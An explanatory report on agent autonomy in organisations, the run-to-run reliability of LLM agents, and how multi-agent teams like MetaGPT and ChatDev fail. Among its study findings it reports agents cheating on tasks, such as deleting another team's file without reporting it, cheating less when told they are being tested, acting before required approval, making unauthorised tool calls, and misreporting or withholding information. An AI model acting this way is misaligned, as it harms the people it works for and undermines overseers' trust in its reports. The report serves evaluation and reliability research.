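A service is one teacher's ability to teach one course. In the version without an organisation, the program creates the teachers one after another. T1 starts alone with three services, so its service wealth is 3/3. T2 adds two more, and T1's service wealth falls to 3/5. T3 and T4 add one each, so T1 ends at 3/7, or about 43%.

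T1 can teach the same three courses throughout and nobody has gained control over it, so the fall does not reflect a loss of autonomy as Tamrabet and colleagues define it. T1 could already teach everything that T2 teaches. If the formula counted each course only once, T1 would stay at 3/3 when T2 arrived, then fall to 3/4 and 3/5. Service wealth is more useful for comparing agents at one moment. T1 has 3/7 while T3 and T4 have 1/7 each, which fits the finding that T1 rarely has to search for help while they do so repeatedly. Tamrabet and colleagues measure how often an agent searches by dividing its number of searches by the number of behaviours it has carried out, where a behaviour is a routine such as waiting for messages.

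Behavioural wealth is an agent's share of the behaviours that the designer has programmed. In the version with departments, a teacher has two, registering with the department and waiting for messages. A head has those two and also watches for new sessions. The total is five, which gives the teacher 2/5 and the head 3/5. Tamrabet and colleagues had expected organisation to make little difference to this metric. But teachers who watched for sessions themselves when there were no departments now wait for somebody to approach them, and this loss of initiative seems more important than the fractions indicate.

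A third metric concerns refusals:

$$NoPSD(A) = \frac{\text{services that } A \text{ has provided}}{\text{requests that } A \text{ has received}}.$$

Tamrabet and colleagues expected departments to raise this figure, because a head can overrule a refusal. They report it only for T1, and only in the version with departments, so there is nothing to compare it with. It briefly reaches 2, which would mean two services per request, because the program counts T1's registration as a service, though nobody requested it. The figure rises while the IT head's requests come in and falls once many requests come from Mathematics, because T1's timetable is full by then. This is what one would expect if a head has authority only within the department.

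The other four metrics are searches per unit of time, searches for each service, requests per completed behaviour, and the searches per behaviour that set T1 apart from T3 and T4. In the version with departments, only the department heads search. They also handle many of the calls, proposals and refusals that every teacher had to handle in the version without them. Tamrabet and colleagues conclude that organisation reduces the communication load and makes agents more effective.

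There is reasonable evidence that the teachers have a lighter load, since this follows from the design and is consistent with the message counts. The evidence for effectiveness is much weaker, because Tamrabet and colleagues do not report how many sessions were assigned a teacher, how long that took or how good the timetables were. The two versions also differ in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of authority from the effects of smaller groups or two extra coordinating agents.

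None of the seven metrics measures predictability, and Tamrabet and colleagues report no repeated runs. They could have measured it by presenting the same 29 sessions many times in different orders and counting how often each session went to the same teacher. Even then, this timetable would be an easy test. Only one teacher is qualified for each of 19 sessions, so anyone can name the teacher in advance, with or without departments. (These are not the same 19 sessions that the heads can fill by order.) The study therefore supports a claim about who relays messages and who makes the final decision. It leaves open whether departments make a group of agents more predictable, and four teachers would be too few to settle that for a large organisation.

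### Losing one freedom and keeping another

Tamrabet and colleagues conclude that a department head is more autonomous than a teacher, even though a head cannot teach any sessions and depends on the teachers for all of them. Schillo and Fischer (2004), in *A Taxonomy of Autonomy in Multiagent Organisation*, avoid this difficulty by distinguishing eight kinds of autonomy that do not add up to one quantity. Most of these kinds depend on how the designer sets up the group.

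| Kind of autonomy | An agent gives it up when |
|---|---|
| Skill and resource | it needs other members' abilities or time |
| Goal | it promises to do certain work only within the group |
| Representational | another member speaks for it to outsiders |
| Deontic | another member may order, permit or forbid its work |
| Planning | another member draws up its schedule |
| Income | it accepts fixed pay that it cannot renegotiate |
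| Exit | it cannot leave the group when it wants to |
| Processing | it merges with other agents into one |

When T1 joins the IT department, it loses deontic autonomy towards its own head but keeps it towards the head of Mathematics. It also loses some representational autonomy, because the heads handle requests between departments. Service wealth would not reflect the loss of T1's right to refuse its head's orders, since its skills are unchanged and it can still teach three courses.

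A designer can often choose which kind of autonomy to take away. Schillo and Fischer list four ways to hand over a task: payment, a favour that the giver hopes will be returned, a vote, and authority. If the IT head paid teachers to take unpopular sessions instead of ordering them to, T1 would keep its right to refuse, and the head would be less sure of filling the sessions.

Authority also depends on agents remaining members of the organisation. Premm and Kirn, in *Autonomous Agents in Multiagent Organizations*, give the example of self-driving cars that travel as a group to save road space and reduce air resistance. The cars can drive close together because each accepts rules that make its behaviour predictable to the others. But an organisation of autonomous agents cannot stop a member from withdrawing when the member's goals conflict with its own. Schillo and Fischer's options include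 a notice period, which lets members leave but gives the others time to prepare.

The freedom to leave matters most when one group belongs to another. Schillo and Fischer point out that a group with no right to dissolve could still cease to exist if all its members were free to leave. A company's own agents normally cannot leave, but a shop's refund desk might rely on a fraud-checking agent that another firm runs. If that firm can withdraw the agent without notice, the shop should not promise its customers a decision within a day unless it has another way to check for fraud.

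## How repeatable individual AI agents are

Agents built on language models often act differently when they receive the same messages in the same order, whereas ordinary programs, such as the teachers in the timetable experiment, normally do the same thing every time. A refund agent might approve a request in three runs and refuse it in two others, although the customer, the order and the policy are identical. Models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Runs can differ even at a temperature of zero, where a model always takes the most likely word, because tiny rounding errors in the calculation vary with the load on the server and can change which word comes out as most likely.

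In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured such differences in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it.

### Five runs of each task

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. They took 165 questions from GAIA, a collection for general-purpose assistants. Many of these questions take several steps, such as finding a figure on the web and combining it with data from a spreadsheet. The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds, and it succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser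 and colleagues used only the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with simulated faults such as timeouts, and with altered tools, such as one that gave a time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. An AI model then read the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results to check for broken rules, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid.

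| Dimension | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing again? | Results, actions and costs across five runs |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Success with the change, divided by success without it |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Stated confidence compared with actual success |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Violations in the trace, weighted by severity |

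In this table, "predictability" refers only to how well an agent's own confidence predicts whether it will succeed. An organisation may be able to foresee an agent's failures from its past runs even if that confidence is uninformative. Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an overall score but report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

### Scoring the repeats

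Outcome consistency depends on how often an agent succeeds at each task:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \operatorname{average}\left[(2p_t - 1)^2\right],$$

where $p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$ and the average covers all tasks. Four successes in five runs give $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$, and three give 0.04. Five successes give 1, but so do five failures, because the formula rewards agreement between runs and ignores whether the agent did the task well.

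Suppose two refund agents each settle 60% of complaints correctly. One gets the same 60% right in every run and scores 1 for repeatability. The other has a 60% chance of getting each complaint right, and its score approaches 0.04 over many runs. A manager can plan around the first agent's failures but not the second's. Five runs is a small number for telling such agents apart, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on each complaint would still score 0.2 on average.

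The researchers corrected this formula after publishing a preprint. According to the project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the earlier version gave zero to every task with mixed results, so succeeding in four of five attempts scored no higher than succeeding in three.

To compare the order of an agent's actions, Rabanser and colleagues count the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one run's list of actions into another's. They divide this count, $d(a,b)$, by the length of the longer list and average over all pairs of runs on the same task:

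$$C^{s}_{\text{traj}} = 1 - \operatorname{average}\left[\frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}\right].$$

In one run, the agent at the refund desk might look up the order, check the policy, ask the customer to confirm and then pay the refund. If it checks the policy before looking up the order in another run, two of the four steps need replacing to match the first run, so the score is 0.5. A companion score compares only how often each kind of action occurs, and these two runs match perfectly on that score.

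Calibration is the match between confidence and success. The researchers sort tasks into groups with similar stated confidence and calculate

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar c_b\rvert.$$

Group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks, $\bar y_b$ is the share of those tasks that succeeded, and $\bar c_b$ is the agent's average confidence in them. Suppose an agent is 90% confident about ten complaints and 60% confident about another ten, and gets six right in each group. The gaps between its confidence and its success rate are 0.3 and 0, which average 0.15, so it scores 0.85.

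A well-calibrated agent may still be unable to pick out its failures. If it reports 60% confidence every time and is right 60% of the time, it gets a perfect calibration score of 1, but the manager can't tell from its confidence which cases to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, by taking every pair of one success and one failure and counting how often the agent was more confident about the success.

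### At least once or every time

Researchers write the chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts as pass@k, and the chance of succeeding in all $k$ as pass^k. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently of the others, these are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

If attempts are independent, an agent with an 80% success rate has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. The higher figure matters to a programmer who can test five versions of a program and keep one that works. The lower figure is more relevant to a refund desk that pays immediately, because nobody can discard the bad attempts. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if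 it acts autonomously without review.

Estimating pass^k takes many runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses a standard formula for $c$ successes in $n$ runs:

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Eight successes in ten runs give 2.2% for $k=8$, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. Ten runs are far too few to establish that. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would give eight users in a row a good experience about 17% of the time. The formula is right on average over many tests, but a single test of ten runs can only give 100% (if all ten succeed), 20% (if nine do), 2.2% (if eight do) or zero.

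### Similar actions in a different order

All 15 agents on the Princeton tracker are more consistent from run to run in the kinds of action they take than in the order they take them. Their scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for kinds of action and from 0.58 to 0.78 for order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and attribute it to weak planning.

The order of actions clearly varies, but the gap between the scores probably exaggerates how much steadier the choice of actions is. If one run has three look-ups and a payment, and another has two look-ups and two payments, the single changed step takes 0.25 off the order score but less than 0.05 off the score for kinds of action. How much the order matters depends on the rules. The refund agent may look up the purchase and the policy in either order, but it must not pay before checking eligibility. The shop could enforce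 that restriction with software that rejects a payment until the check is complete, and let the agent choose the rest of the order.

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. A simpler explanation for consistent results is that weak agents fail consistently. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the tracker succeeds in only 16.7% of runs, yet it has the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

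The paths that agents take offer better evidence for the researchers' suggestion. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* listed 12 agents in June 2026. The three that answered more than 60% of questions correctly scored 0.49 to 0.54 for consistency in the order of their actions, while the six that answered fewer than 35% correctly scored 0.54 to 0.73. Part of this difference may come from the number of actions taken. Gemini and Claude models took many more actions on hard questions than on easy ones, and a long search has more steps whose order can vary.

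### The more structured benchmark

Newer models were moderately more reliable than older ones on τ-bench, but hardly more reliable on GAIA. An agent in τ-bench has a short list of airline tools, whereas one working on GAIA can browse the web and write its own code. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the tighter structure may make consistent behaviour easier, but they caution that task difficulty and the way they ran the tests may also have contributed. The live web can also change between runs, while the simulated airline starts from the same database every time. Isolating the effect of a smaller action space would require giving the same agent the same tasks with more tools and with fewer.

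The results for reworded instructions fit the structural explanation. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when the wording changed, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues reason that an agent which slightly misreads a customer in τ-bench still has only a few valid tool calls to choose from, while a similar misreading on GAIA can start a completely different web search.

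However, structure did not help the agents judge their own work. They were better calibrated on GAIA than on τ-bench, where almost all were severely overconfident. Most models' confidence there was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A refund desk that relies on the agent deciding a refund to escalate doubtful cases would therefore need other signals too, such as the size of the claim or a mismatch between the order and the complaint.

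Agents seemed to cope very well with technical faults, with many scores close to 1, but the test was milder than it sounds. It introduced faults into 20% of tool calls. In the code outline that Rabanser and colleagues provide, the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would see an error in only

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

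of calls, or about 2%. A company whose payment service is sometimes down for an hour can't infer much from these scores.

### Newer models

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. The overall reliability score is a somewhat unfair measure of that progress, because a third of it is robustness, which was already at least 0.84 for every agent and had little room to improve. The finding about repeated runs is stronger evidence, because outcome consistency had plenty of room to rise. In late November 2026 the tracker still covered the same 15 models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest, so evidence on later models has to come from other tests.

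*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated working day in an organisation, with another model playing the colleagues. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 68.2% of single runs. Over three runs, it completed 50.0% of the tasks every time and 16.0% never, and the outcome varied between runs for the other 34.0%. If every task had been equally hard, the same success rate would have meant completing about 32% of tasks every time and about 3% never. Three successes are weak evidence that a task is safe to delegate, because an agent with an 80% chance of success on each run would succeed three times in a row about half the time.

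In one task, the agent runs a television station's schedule and has to move a show because of a network broadcast. It must not offer the show's advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra followed this rule in only one of three runs. In the other two it offered a slot too early, and in one of those it then tried to withdraw the offer. Across the eleven models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks but only 61.3% of the checks of discretion and fairness. More reasoning reduced failures to act by 30% but reduced failures to hold back by only 10%.

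These rates are probably worse than a company would see in ordinary work, since Barres and colleagues accepted only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. The simulated coworkers' messages are also mostly unscripted, so an agent may face slightly different conversations in each run. Some of the variation therefore comes from the coworkers rather than the agent, as it would in a real office.

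How much results vary also depends on the model. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that, when 50 tasks were repeated, scores varied on 18% of them for OpenAI's GPT-Sol and 46% for Anthropic's Sonnet. Estimates of repeatability can differ a good deal between rounds of testing. In a separate round of 87 tasks, including those 50, Sonnet's scores varied on only 25%. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once in that round, but only 12 of them in all five runs.

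Some agents repeat the same failures when they retry a task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks. In the "stop" category, GPT-6 Astra was right all three times on every task that it got right at least once. In the "divert" category, 11 of the 13 agents had no task that they got right all three times, and the same failures kept recurring, so further attempts would be of little use.

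A company that wants to compare two good agents may need many more than three or five runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of a 500-task programming benchmark in which detecting a two-percentage-point difference in success rate took about 9 runs of every task, and detecting a one-point difference took about 36. Rabanser and colleagues had only 26 airline tasks, so small gaps between models in their τ-bench results mean little.

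### How often agents cheat

An agent may give the same result every time because it cheats every time. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

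| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of this table are far too large to be chance, but those near the top are less certain. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. An average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. An agent with a 4% rate might always cheat in one scenario out of 25, which a company could find and block, or it might cheat occasionally in all of them.

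Agents may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one test stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed. The results come from a single artificial scenario, and peralice calls them very tentative. If the effect is general, companies can expect more cheating in real use than in tests that a model recognises.

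### Is reliability just capability?

Until agents are perfectly accurate, measuring reliability separately is useful because two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, one on the same tasks in every run and the other on different tasks each time. One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that always succeeds, since it is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time. But they reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that benchmarks keep getting harder.

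The objection becomes fairly strong for results well before agents are perfect. An agent with an average success rate of $a$ cannot have an outcome consistency below $(2a-1)^2$. That minimum is only 0.04 at a success rate of 60%, but 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The objection is much weaker for the rest of an agent's behaviour. An organisation that knows an agent succeeds 95% of the time still doesn't know which 5% will fail, how much a run will cost, or whether the agent checked a customer's identity before changing a booking. GPT-6.2 Astra's results in *CoworkerBench* also suggest that the best models are still some way from 95% on work that depends on other people's approval.

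Another objection is that organisations may want variety. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be nearly useless, and an agent that can solve a problem in several ways may get past obstacles that would stop one with a fixed routine. Rabanser and colleagues agree that more consistency is not always better, but reply that users can reweight or omit measures, and can use the consistency of an agent's path to diagnose problems instead of treating it as a target.

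This answer suits a company choosing an agent for one job, but it makes the overall score less useful as a general ranking. A company handling refunds would want nearly identical complaints to get identical results and every run to include the identity check. It may not care whether the agent reads the policy or the customer's order first, in which case it would have no reason to prefer an agent with a higher order score.

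### From one agent to a team

Rabanser and colleagues tested single agents and left teams for future research. Some of their measurements still matter for teams, especially those for reworded instructions, because agents in a team write instructions for each other. At the refund desk, the reading agent may summarise the same complaint in different words each time. Suppose the deciding agent gets 90% of complaints right with the wording its developers tested, and other wordings reduce its success rate to 84% of that level. It would then get about 76% right, even if every summary were accurate. A protocol that replaces the free-text summary with a form would remove much of this variation.

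Repeated runs of one agent also give some idea of whether voting will help. Suppose two agents are each right 80% of the time. If the first has an independent 80% chance of success on every complaint, a majority vote over three runs raises its success rate to about 90%. If the second is perfectly consistent and always fails on the same fifth of complaints, voting leaves it at 80%. Voting across different models might help, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that language models often share training data and may make the same mistakes.

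A company has to run the whole team of agents repeatedly on the same tasks to see what happens when one agent treats another's invented fact as established, because single-agent tests can't show this. The formula for outcome consistency works unchanged on the team's final result, but the one for the order of actions would need adapting. When two agents work at the same time, their steps can interleave differently from run to run even if each agent does exactly what it did before.

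## Agent teams that follow written procedures, and how they fail

One agent's mistake does the most damage when other agents build on it. In 2023, two groups of researchers tried to prevent this by organising language-model agents like a software company, with job titles, a fixed order of work and rules for handing work over. The models behind their systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev, are now obsolete, but other researchers have since read many traces of the systems' runs, so there is good evidence about how such teams fail.

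### Job titles and documents

In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) gave their agents five roles: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester. Each role has a profile with a goal and constraints, which becomes part of the model's prompt. The product manager turns a user's request into a requirements document. The architect turns this into a technical design, the project manager splits the design into tasks, the engineer writes the code, and the tester writes tests and looks for bugs. Hong and colleagues borrowed this order from the standard operating procedures of human software companies. It makes MetaGPT mostly a workflow, although the engineer can change course, because it runs its code, reads any errors and tries again up to three times.

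Hong and colleagues wanted to stop errors from growing as agents passed work along in free text, and to avoid idle chatter, such as one agent asking another about lunch. Their agents therefore exchange documents with set headings. Each agent publishes its documents to a shared pool, takes from the pool those relevant to its role, and starts work only once it has everything it needs.

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) kept the job titles and the fixed order but let the agents talk. It divided the work into design, coding and testing, and split these phases into five smaller tasks. In each task, an instructor agent says what to do and an assistant agent does it. Their conversation ends after two rounds that leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds at most. Before answering, the assistant can ask for missing details, such as the exact name of a software library. Only the agreed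 solution goes on to the next phase.

Qian and colleagues knew that agents in conversation tend to swap roles, so that the assistant starts giving the orders. They tried to prevent this "role flipping" with instructions in both agents' prompts.

### From a drawing program to a colour meter

The appendix to *MetaGPT* follows one request through the whole company. A user asks for a Python program for drawing pictures, but the product manager's requirements document describes a colour meter, which displays the red, green and blue values of any point on the screen. The document lists goals, the wishes of imagined users and five competing products.

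The architect plans a program that reads the colour under the mouse pointer, and divides it into four files. Under the heading for open questions, it writes, "The requirement is clear to me." The project manager turns each file into a task. The engineer's file for picking colours contains a button that opens a standard colour menu and remembers the user's choice. The tester then writes two tests, one to check that the colour is black at the start and the other to check that the program can store and return a new colour.

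Hong and colleagues may have printed documents from two different runs, since they label the diagrams and the finished program "Drawing App". If the documents do come from one run, the first agent misread the request and the other four worked on the wrong product. The procedure would not have caught this, because a document can have every required heading and still describe the wrong program. The tests would not have caught it either, because they cover neither drawing nor reading colours from the screen. As printed, the tests could not run on their own, because the line that loads the engineer's code is disabled.

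The form at the refund desk has the same weakness, because it can be complete and still contain the wrong amount.

### Each paper's own system wins

MetaGPT solved 85.9% of the short programming exercises in HumanEval, a standard benchmark, at the first attempt. OpenAI had reported 67% for GPT-4, the model behind MetaGPT's best results, but most of this gap did not come from teamwork. When Hong and colleagues ran GPT-4 alone and only extracted the code from its replies, it averaged 81.2%. MetaGPT scored about 81.7% without the step in which the engineer agent runs the code, so the roles and documents seem to have added almost nothing on these exercises.

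They probably helped more on larger programs. Hong and colleagues removed roles from the team and graded the resulting software from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless). The engineer alone scored 1.0 and needed ten human corrections. Adding a product manager, an architect and a project manager raised the score to 4.0 and reduced the corrections to 2.5, but increased the cost from $0.92 to $1.39. These are averages over only two tasks.

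Qian and colleagues kept all the agents but deleted the role descriptions from their prompts. The share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%, and an overall quality score from 0.395 to 0.221. One reason is that a role description can contain instructions about the product. A programmer whose role included a preference for graphical interfaces built them, while one without a role wrote programs that users controlled by typing commands. Here the role description improved the software by adding a requirement rather than by limiting what the programmer could do.

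Both papers compared the two systems, and each found its own system better. Hong and colleagues scored MetaGPT 3.75 out of 4 and ChatDev 2.25 on seven tasks. Qian and colleagues scored ChatDev 0.395 for quality and MetaGPT 0.152, using GPT-3.5 for both. The tasks, models and measures all differed, so it is hard to say which system was better in general. Neither comparison measured whether a team would produce the same program twice, or how often its agents kept to their roles.

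### Fourteen ways to fail

Finding out how agents reach a result requires reading their traces. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read traces from seven systems for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* The systems were MetaGPT; ChatDev; HyperAgent, which repairs software; AppWorld, whose agents operate everyday apps; AG2, which they used for mathematics; and two general assistants, Magentic-One and OpenManus.

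Six annotators began with 150 traces and derived categories of failure from what they read, without a list prepared in advance. Three of them then labelled the same traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They reached an agreement of 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the annotators agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. If chance alone produced 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 would mean that they agreed 94% of the time. This is high, though it came after the annotators had settled their differences, and people can agree on a label without knowing what caused the failure. A model judge, whose agreement with the human labels was 0.77, then extended the labelling to more than 1,600 traces.

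| Group | Failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a finished step | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
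| | Not asking when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.9% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking wrongly | 9.1% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending the task too early | 6.2% |

One run can contain several of these failures, so the table does not give the share of runs in which each occurred. The shares also depend on which systems and tasks the researchers chose. An earlier version of the paper, based on about 200 traces, put the three groups at 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, and called the first group "specification issues". *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those figures.

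Agents rarely disobeyed their roles outright, at least by the annotators' definition. In one case from ChatDev, the chief product officer was supposed to work out the requirements with the chief executive, but set the product's direction and made the final decisions alone. The agents still spoke in the correct order throughout. *ATC* (2026), which proposes a way to keep agents in their roles, also points out that MetaGPT's fixed sequence of messages does not stop an agent from writing a message that oversteps its role.

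In AppWorld, a supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in to an account. The phone agent had access to the rule that the username must be a phone number, but it did not mention this when the supervisor supplied a username in the wrong format. The supervisor did not ask what was wrong, and gave up after several failed attempts. Either agent could have saved the task with one sentence, so the choice between recording this as withholding information and recording it as failing to ask is somewhat arbitrary.

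In one checking failure, a reviewing agent approved a chess program that ChatDev wrote, although the program had errors when it ran. The agent had made sure that the code would compile, meaning that the computer could translate it into a runnable form, but had not played a game or compared the program with the rules of chess. The review took place at the right point in the procedure, so a manager who looked only at whether each step had been done would have found nothing missing.

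Cemri and colleagues' 14 categories leave out many problems that software developers meet in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and sorted them into 65 types. About 63% of the failures belonged to types with no counterpart in the 14 categories. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that the categories for repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations have no equivalent when agents work for different owners and keep their own records, because these categories assume a shared process.

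### Better descriptions and more checks

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair two of the systems. In ChatDev, they first rewrote the role descriptions so that only the more senior agent could end a conversation, and told the reviewer to look for unusual cases specific to the task. Separately, they changed the structure so that the team kept revising its work until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that they had dealt with every review comment, or until they reached a maximum number of rounds.

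For AG2, they wrote a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer. They also tried a new team with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, in which only the verifier could end the task.

| System and test | Original | Better descriptions | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2, mathematics with GPT-4 | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
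| AG2, mathematics with GPT-4o | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The gains on small programs come from small counts of 8, 11 and 13 correct programs out of 32. An improvement of three programs could easily be luck, and even the best version failed on 19. In mathematics, the clearer prompt did at least as well as a separate verifier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reasonably treats these repairs as plausible for the systems concerned and warns against treating them as recipes for other systems.

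Better role descriptions therefore seem to help, but most of ChatDev's failures remained. This is unsurprising, because agents disobeyed their roles in only 1.5% of the recorded failures, and a reviewer that checks only whether code compiles may be following its description exactly. The new structure also changed when the process could end, but an agent still decided whether the comments had been dealt with, and it could be wrong.

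### Roles as text and roles as permission

A role can be a description in a prompt or a set of actions that the surrounding software allows an agent to take. MetaGPT's roles combine the two. The software gives roles different tools, such as web search for the product manager and code execution for the engineer, and makes an agent wait for the documents it needs. The rest of the role is prompt text, so the software does not prevent the product manager from describing a colour meter when the user wanted a drawing program.

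The difference between regimentation and written instructions matters most when an agent attempts something outside its role. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test of software that sits between agents and their tools. When only the prompt limited which tools an agent could use, the rate of unauthorised calls was 48.5% to 68.5%. With an explicit list of permitted tools in the prompt, it fell to between 4% and 37%. When the software removed the other tools from the agent's view, the rate was zero, which is what regimentation guarantees.

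At the refund desk, the sentence "you only read complaints and never issue refunds" gives the reading agent its role as text. Taking away the agent's password to the payment service enforces the ban on refunds through permissions. The manager can then rule out payments by this agent without knowing anything about the model.

Permissions do much less for the quality of the work. The shop has to let the reading agent send summaries, and a summary may omit that the customer has already received a refund. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) gives an example in which an agent stays within its permissions but harms another agent by misreporting how serious its own incident is. In most of the 14 failures, too, agents use only permissions they should have, such as when one misunderstands a requirement or approves a faulty program.

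Software can still check some of what agents write. *Maat* (2026) describes a system that uses fixed rules to check each handover, for example for missing fields or names that don't match earlier messages. It also compares the output with the agent's declared role, although *Maat* acknowledges that evidence for this part is limited. The system in *ATC* estimates how far each message has strayed from the sender's role and has the sender rewrite it before other agents see it. The estimate can be wrong, so this method offers less certainty than removing a tool, but it can be applied to text that permissions cannot cover.

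### Would better models have avoided this?

Many of the traces that Cemri and colleagues studied came from models such as GPT-4o, so the limits of those models may explain the failures. A stronger model might remember the whole conversation, notice that a username has the wrong format, and test a chess program by playing it. The repairs to ChatDev improved results without a change of model, so the team's organisation was part of the problem, but a better model might have made those repairs unnecessary.

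Stronger models seem to fail in fewer ways. In a follow-up with IBM, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied the same categories to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* reports results from 310 traces across three models. Runs with Gemini 3 Flash contained 2.6 kinds of failure on average, usually around a single obstacle, while those with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B contained 5.3, because early errors led to others. Wrong verification was still nearly universal. Cemri and colleagues advise companies to count an incident as resolved only when there is outside evidence, such as an alarm that has stopped, rather than rely on the model's own claim of success. They also recommend that ordinary software decide when the agent is finished.

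Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured more directly what teamwork costs. They used 32 puzzles that a single model could usually solve, such as finding a route through a map. They then gave each of two copies of the model half of the information and let them talk for up to 50 exchanges. The cost of teamwork is the difference in average score:

$$\text{tax} = s_{\text{alone}} - s_{\text{pair}}.$$

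If a model scores 0.9 alone and 0.6 as a pair, the tax is 0.3, or a third of its solo score. Across 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the loss shrank steadily as the models became more capable. The weakest models lost about half of their success, and even the strongest lost some. In failed runs, agents tended to invent facts, fail to ask their partner for missing ones, skip combining both halves, or accept an answer without working it out again. Adding an instruction against each of these habits recovered a substantial part of the loss. This resembles the failed login in AppWorld, and it supports the middle position that better models and better instructions both reduce such failures, though neither had removed them by the time of these tests.

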